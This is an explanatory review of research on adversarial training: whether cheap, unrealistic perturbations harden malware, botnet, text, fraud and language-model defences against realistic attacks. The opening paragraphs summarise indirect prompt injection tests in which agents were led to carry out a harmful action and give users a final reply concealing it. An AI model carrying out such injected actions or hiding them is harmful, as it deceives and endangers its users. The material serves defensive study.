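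*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested how well perplexity separates genuine documents from those designed to degrade the answers of systems that look up information before replying. On a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, perplexity scored 0.548 and 0.760 on two sets of general questions and 0.197 on financial ones. The low score means the adversarial financial documents were usually more predictable than the genuine ones. Rejecting unusually predictable text instead would penalise the clearest legitimate documents.

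*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest recent test of indirect injection, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out a harmful action and then give its user a final reply that did not reveal it. An automatic judge scored the reply. The injection did not have to be concealed in the email or file that carried it, and nobody assessed how that document would look to someone who opened it.

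Dziemian and colleagues argue that users tend to see only the agent's final response. This assumption is reasonable when the agent summarises a hundred emails, but less reasonable when a programmer reviews the same code change as the agent. Participants also saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the attack success rates are an upper bound for attacks of this kind in a single turn.

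The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a similar test using 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. The injected text had to go somewhere an outsider could reasonably reach, with room for text of any length. These conditions cover what the attacker can do but not whether a reader would accept the text. Where people read the documents, some of the successful injections in either test might fail because someone would notice them first. Finding out how many would require showing the documents to people who don't know about the attack, as Eisenhofer and colleagues did with altered papers.

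## Whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic ones

A company can prepare its malware detector for attacks by adding altered malware to the training data. Altering real programs is slow, though, because someone has to run each one in isolation to check that it still works. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that editing a real Windows program took 45.3 seconds on average, while changing a program's feature vector took 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, 1,500 altered programs take about 19 hours and 1,500 altered vectors take three seconds.

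Across text, botnet traffic and Windows malware, realistic examples took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to make as unrealistic ones. They also need more human work, because someone has to devise the edits or write the rules. Defenders would therefore like to train on feature vectors that are quick and easy to make, even ones that match no real program, as long as the model learns to resist real attacks.

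### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the numbers inside a model, θ, to make its errors on the training data small. Adversarial training tries to make the errors small even on the worst permitted alteration of each example:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \models \Omega}\; \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *h*θ is the model, ℓ measures its error, and E is the average over examples *x* with labels *y* from the training data *D*. The inner part is an attack, which looks for the perturbation δ within the limits Ω that causes the largest error. The outer part changes the model to reduce that error. Each altered example keeps its original label, so disguised malware is still labeled malware.

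In full adversarial training, the defender repeats the attack throughout training because the model's weaknesses shift as it changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes eight to ten times as much computation as normal training. Two other methods take less computation. The defender can generate altered examples once and retrain the model on the old and new data together, or train normally and add a few rounds on altered examples at the end.

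The altered vectors in the formula need not be realistic. If Ω allows everything a real attacker can do, plus many impossible changes, a model that withstands every change in Ω will also withstand the real attacks. This follows from the first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues, that a real attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack exists under a suitable Ω.

In practice, Ω may leave out some real changes, or the attack used in training may find only a few of the perturbations that Ω allows. Even with a thorough attack, training can lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by teaching it to resist impossible changes.

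### Botnets, text and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained some models on unrealistic examples and others on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked them all with the realistic method. For text, the realistic method was TextFooler, which replaces words, and the unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which misspells them. For botnet traffic, the realistic method was FENCE, which keeps related fields in a network log consistent, and the unrealistic one was PGD, a gradient attack without such constraints. For malware, the realistic method was AIMED, which edits program files and checks that they still work.

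The table shows robust accuracy, the share of altered examples that a model classifies correctly. The unrealistic examples for botnets and malware came from projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Data | Realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
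| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

None of PGD's botnet records obeyed the rules for real traffic, but training on them protected the detectors as well as training on FENCE's records did. The Neris result is the most impressive, because FENCE had fooled the original detector every time. The Rbot detector was poor even on unaltered traffic, scoring 63.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Its perfect robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence about detectors good enough to use.

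For text, training on misspellings gave less than a third of the improvement that training on TextFooler's examples gave. Models trained on TextFooler's examples still misclassified most of the texts it altered.

For malware, training on PGD's vectors had almost no effect. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a search method that Simonetto and colleagues built to follow written rules. All of its vectors obeyed the malware rules, but training on them slightly lowered robust accuracy, to 75.8%, so obeying the rules was not enough to make an example useful for training.

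They then tested whether using more of the quickly generated examples would make up for their lower quality. For text, they extended training from 5 rounds to 20, which brought the total time spent on misspellings close to the time spent on TextFooler's examples. Training on misspellings still protected less well. For malware, they increased the number of vectors from 1,500 to 6,000, which did not help either.

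Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if quickly generated, unrealistic examples do not help on a small scale, they never will, however much computing time is available. The malware experiment is too small to support that. Making 6,000 PGD vectors takes about 12 seconds, and PGD could have made about 34 million in the time AIMED needed. Still, the flat results suggest that the vectors had the wrong characteristics, so more of them would probably not have helped.

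### Do the attacks move examples the same way?

To explain the results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks moved each example. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which a cheap and a realistic attack moved the same example. For distance, they used a ratio they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\text{distance from the original to the altered example}}{\text{distance from the original to the nearest genuine example of the target class}}$$

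For malware, the target class is harmless programs, so an aggressiveness of 1 means that the attack moved the malware as far as its original distance from the nearest correctly classified harmless program.

| Data | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
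| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware attacks clearly differ from the others. A cosine similarity of 0.39 corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees, and AIMED moved programs about 2,000 times as far as PGD did. Training on vectors so close to the originals could hardly prepare the detector for changes as large as AIMED's.

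This makes it hard to tell how much realism mattered. PGD's changes were tiny as well as unrealistic, and the study has no unrealistic malware vectors that moved as far as AIMED's. PGD also needs a gradient, and the detector was a random forest, which has none. The researchers therefore generated PGD's vectors by attacking a separate neural network, and some of them may not have exposed any weakness in the random forest.

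AIMED's average of 42.26 may also overstate the typical difference. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, whose average was 0.02, and a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED. The two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few very large changes account for much of AIMED's average.

The direction and distance that attacks move examples do not explain why training on unrealistic examples worked so much better for botnets than for text. By both measures, realistic and unrealistic attacks were about as similar for text as for botnets. On Neris, FENCE moved records four times as far as PGD, yet training on PGD examples gave complete protection against FENCE.

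The text figures are also less informative than they look, because Dyrmishi and colleagues measured text in the classifier's last layer, where the model has nearly finished separating its two labels. Any two attacks that make the classifier label a positive review as negative are likely to shift the review's representation in a similar direction in that layer, however different their wording is.

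Their other explanations are more convincing. In the Neris data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Once the detector relied less heavily on that number, neither attack worked. A film review has no such single weak point, since an attacker can replace many different words. TextFooler's examples were also more spread out than DeepWordBug's, by about 72% for positive film reviews. However, the measure of spread adds up distances over all successful examples, so it also rises if an attack succeeds more often.

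### What counted as realistic

"Realistic" means something different in each part of the study. For malware, it means a program file that runs. For botnet traffic, it means a feature vector that follows written rules, because Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that altered the traffic itself. Training on unrealistic examples clearly succeeded only for botnet traffic, where one kind of vector protected against another.

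Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, collected normal and denial-of-service traffic on a test network. They tested intrusion detectors against attacks that altered either the traffic itself or the features extracted from it. They call hardening with feature-space perturbations questionable, especially against attacks on the traffic. Their training examples came from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and is usually weaker than PGD, so stronger examples might have worked better. Still, the success against FENCE is not a good reason to expect protection against altered traffic.

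For text, both the "realistic" and "unrealistic" examples are strings that someone could type. Dyrmishi and colleagues count TextFooler as realistic because synonyms should preserve meaning and grammar. But in their own example, a "poorly executed comedy" becomes a "faintly executed comedy", and human judges in earlier studies often found that TextFooler changed the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues checked realism with proofreading software instead of people. Correcting the spelling removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's, which shows that most of TextFooler's examples survive automatic cleaning.

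A misspelt insult can be quite realistic, as Chen and colleagues found on social media. One of the three text datasets consists of offensive tweets, and a defender who expects people to misspell insults to disguise them would want DeepWordBug's examples in the training data.

Bad synonyms could also distort the results. If TextFooler turns a positive review into a negative one, training teaches the model to label it positive, and the robustness test counts that wrong answer as correct. This probably does not explain most of the gap, because readers usually gave TextFooler's reviews their original label.

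A more likely explanation is that a model learns to resist the kind of edit it saw in training. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on TextFooler also protected against PWWS, a second attack they consider realistic, but both attacks replace words with synonyms. They did not report the reverse test, whether training on TextFooler protects against misspellings. The text experiment may show only that training on one word-replacement attack protects against another.

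### When cheap examples protect better

An experiment with Android malware separates realism from similarity more clearly. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained more than 1,000 detectors over six months and used two realistic attacks that edit apps in different ways. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues transplants parts of harmless apps and uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid works without that knowledge.

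The low-compute examples in the next table came from JSMA, a gradient attack that changes a few influential features at a time. The detector was a neural network that used either 10,000 or 379 features. The table gives the gain in robust accuracy from training, and both rows in each pair have the same limit on the number of changed features.

| Features | Limit | Trained on | Gain against transplanted parts | Gain against EvadeDroid |
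|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | JSMA (cheap) | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| 10,000 | 50 | Transplanted parts | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 80 | JSMA (cheap) | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| 10,000 | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| 379 | 90 | JSMA (cheap) | 47.8% | 61.0% |
| 379 | 90 | Transplanted parts | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| 379 | 50 | JSMA (cheap) | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| 379 | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0% | 84.8% |

With 10,000 features, training on transplanted parts protected the detector from that attack but hardly at all from EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's unrealistic examples protected it substantially from both, and protected it better from EvadeDroid than training on EvadeDroid's own examples did. With 379 features, EvadeDroid's examples clearly protected best against both attacks.

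Bostani and colleagues attribute much of this to overlap between the features that change in training and those that a later attack changes. A realistic attack may make only a narrow range of edits, so a detector trained on them can remain vulnerable to others. Training on an unrealistic attack that changes more of the important features can then protect the detector better. When the detector uses fewer features, any one attack can leave fewer of them uncovered.

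These findings qualify earlier work. According to Bostani and colleagues, the extended version of Pierazzi and colleagues' paper found that realistic examples gave malware detectors better protection. Cortellazzi and Pierazzi worked on both papers, and the later one calls that benefit conditional. It also disputes the conclusion that adding more examples that are easy to generate never helps, because neural networks often became more robust as the share of altered malware in training rose.

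Training on unrealistic examples can protect a detector but make it perform much worse on unaltered apps. Bostani and colleagues measured that performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The neural networks kept almost the same score after any kind of training. A linear classifier with 379 features gained 74.9% in robust accuracy against transplanted parts when trained on unrealistic PGD examples, and 35.1% when trained on realistic ones. But its F1 score fell from 71.3 to 51.8 with PGD examples and only to 70.9 with realistic ones. A detector that raises many more alarms will also catch more disguised malware, so part of the robustness gained from PGD may be useless in practice.

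The realistic attacks normally take more than 200 seconds per app. For training, the researchers worked out in advance which feature changes each program edit would cause, and applied those changes directly to the feature vectors. This cut the time to about one second, but one round of training could still take 15 hours.

The experiments required so much computation that the researchers fixed the random choices in training instead of repeating each run, so individual figures may be unreliable. For example, one decision tree's robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the limit used in training rose from 50 changed features to 55, then recovered to 49.2% at 60. The broad pattern across many models is better evidence than any single entry in the table.

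Bostani and colleagues also point out that models start with different levels of robustness, so they divide the improvement from training by the largest improvement possible:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_{\text{hardened}} - R_{\text{original}}}{100 - R_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

By this measure, training on PGD examples achieved only 2% of the possible improvement for Windows malware in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, while training on AIMED examples achieved 80%. For text, training on misspellings achieved 1% to 9% of the possible improvement against TextFooler, and training on TextFooler's own examples achieved 12% to 36%. Realism, or at least similarity to the attack, therefore made a much larger difference for malware than might appear from the raw accuracies of 77% and 95%.

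### Vectors that a real change could produce

A defender can avoid much of the effort without training on impossible vectors. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) worked on a model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model takes in reports of what a program does when it runs, such as which files it opens and which Windows functions it calls.

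The researchers listed the changes that an attacker could cause in such a report without breaking the program. The attacker can add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, for example by choosing a different file name. The researchers ruled out replacing function calls, which might break the program, and removing entries, which would require rewriting the program's source code. They also updated related entries together. If a program writes a file and later runs it, a new file name has to appear in both entries.

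An automated attacker learned by trial and error which permitted changes would fool the detector. The researchers then trained the detector on the results, and ran this cycle 15 times. For the final test, they trained a new attacker from scratch and used programs they had set aside.

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
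|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based examples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Feasible changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

These limits are generous because an average report has only about 1,000 entries. Gradient-based training barely helped, but training on feasible changes stopped nearly every attack without reducing accuracy.

The researchers edited the reports instead of building the altered programs, and checked on a few running programs that such edits were possible. Training took 45 hours on average, but they estimate that creating and running every program would have taken about seven years. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that a defender, unlike an attacker, doesn't need a real program, only the features that it would have.

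Training also changed what the detector relied on. At first it relied heavily on files, whose names an attacker can easily change. Later, registry keys and function calls became more important. In a version that also distinguished malware families, the most important evidence became function calls, the only kind of entry the attacker could not replace.

The 0% result applies only to the listed changes, since the test attacker had the same options as the one used in training. An attacker who rewrote the source code could make changes that aren't on the list. The malware also came from only three families, which the researchers chose because they show their harmful behaviour without an internet connection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that training against one kind of change can reduce robustness to others, so training on an incomplete list could make a model more vulnerable to the changes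 left out.

### Changing a payment and recalculating the rest

Fraud detectors use many features that no fraudster can set directly. A payment record contains an amount, a time and a card number, and the bank calculates other features from the card's history, such as total spending in the past hour. If that total is 1,200 euros and includes a payment of 100, lowering the payment to 50 must lower the total to 1,150.

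In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the original fields and updated the calculated ones. They worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software, and used about 34 million online payments. They could easily recalculate some totals exactly. Changing a payment's time affects which other payments fall in the same period, so they trained additional models to estimate the new values of features that depend on this.

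They also replaced the usual norm with a score for what each change costs the fraudster. The scores, based on interviews with fraud experts, are 4 out of 100 for hiding one's location, up to 26 for changing the amount, and 49 for switching to a completely different stolen card. They are illustrative, but they reflect a practical limit on attackers that a distance between feature vectors would not.

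Adversarial training prevented a drop in performance of about 30% under moderately strong attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the original detector did no better than guessing. The adversarially trained detectors performed 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments, a significant drawback for a bank that faces few such attacks. Melo and colleagues did not train a detector on inconsistent records for comparison, so their results do not show how much the recalculation contributed.

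### Embeddings as training material for language models

Adversarial training of a language model requires many attacks, and finding effective text takes a lot of computation. Developers can instead train on shifted embeddings of harmful requests, which are much faster to find but generally don't correspond to any text.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes a training objective with two parts. The first makes the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely when the model receives a shifted version of a harmful request. The second rewards normal answers to ordinary requests, so that the model doesn't become useless by refusing everything.

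Training a model against attacks on its embeddings also helps protect it against attacks that use real text. The best-known method comes from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that this method made models considerably more robust to text attacks and was orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for adversarial text during training. Attacks on embeddings rarely transfer to other models, but they don't need to here because the developer trains the same model that it wants to protect.

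It is less clear that shifted embeddings work as well as text. *SecPO* (2026) tested them as protection against prompt injection. The researchers added ten adjustable embeddings to each training example, starting from those of common words such as "the" and "and". They tried six set-ups with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, varying where the embeddings went and how long the search ran.

After training on embeddings in six different set-ups, between 2.2% and 7.0% of the test attacks succeeded. After training on a fixed collection of text attacks, which required no search during training, only 1.8% succeeded. The best embedding result is close to that, and another set-up might do better, but none of the six justified the extra work. *SecPO* therefore used real text in its other experiments, noting that attackers supply text, not embeddings.

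These results are compatible because embedding training can work much better than no adversarial training but worse than training on a good set of real attacks. The comparison also depends on the task, because a jailbreak comes from the user, while an injection comes from a document that the user wants the model to read.

Developers can also combine the two, as *MixAT* does by adding some text attacks to the shifted embeddings. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this further improved the method and took about as long to run as embedding training alone. A small amount of real text may supply changes that the embeddings miss, without requiring a search for text at every step.

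### Choosing what to train on

Detectors can be trained on edited vectors instead of finished objects. The antivirus and fraud detectors both were, and their designers kept the vectors close to what a real change would produce. This approach is the most promising where someone can list the possible changes and calculate their effects, because it avoids most of the work of making real objects.

If training on realistic examples isn't possible, unrealistic ones are a reasonable substitute when they expose the same weakness as a real attack, as PGD examples did in the Neris data. They can be better than realistic examples from an attack that uses too few kinds of edit. A flexible model also helps because it is more likely to learn from impossible inputs without losing accuracy on ordinary ones.

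Using the same quick attack for training and testing is the greater danger. A malware detector could learn to classify every PGD vector correctly and remain just as vulnerable to edited programs. Realistic examples are therefore most valuable in the final test, where a defender needs far fewer of them than in training. At 45 seconds each, 500 altered Windows programs take a little over six hours to make. Some should use a kind of edit that was not used in training, or the test could miss the failure that Bostani and colleagues found when they tried EvadeDroid on a detector trained only on transplanted parts.
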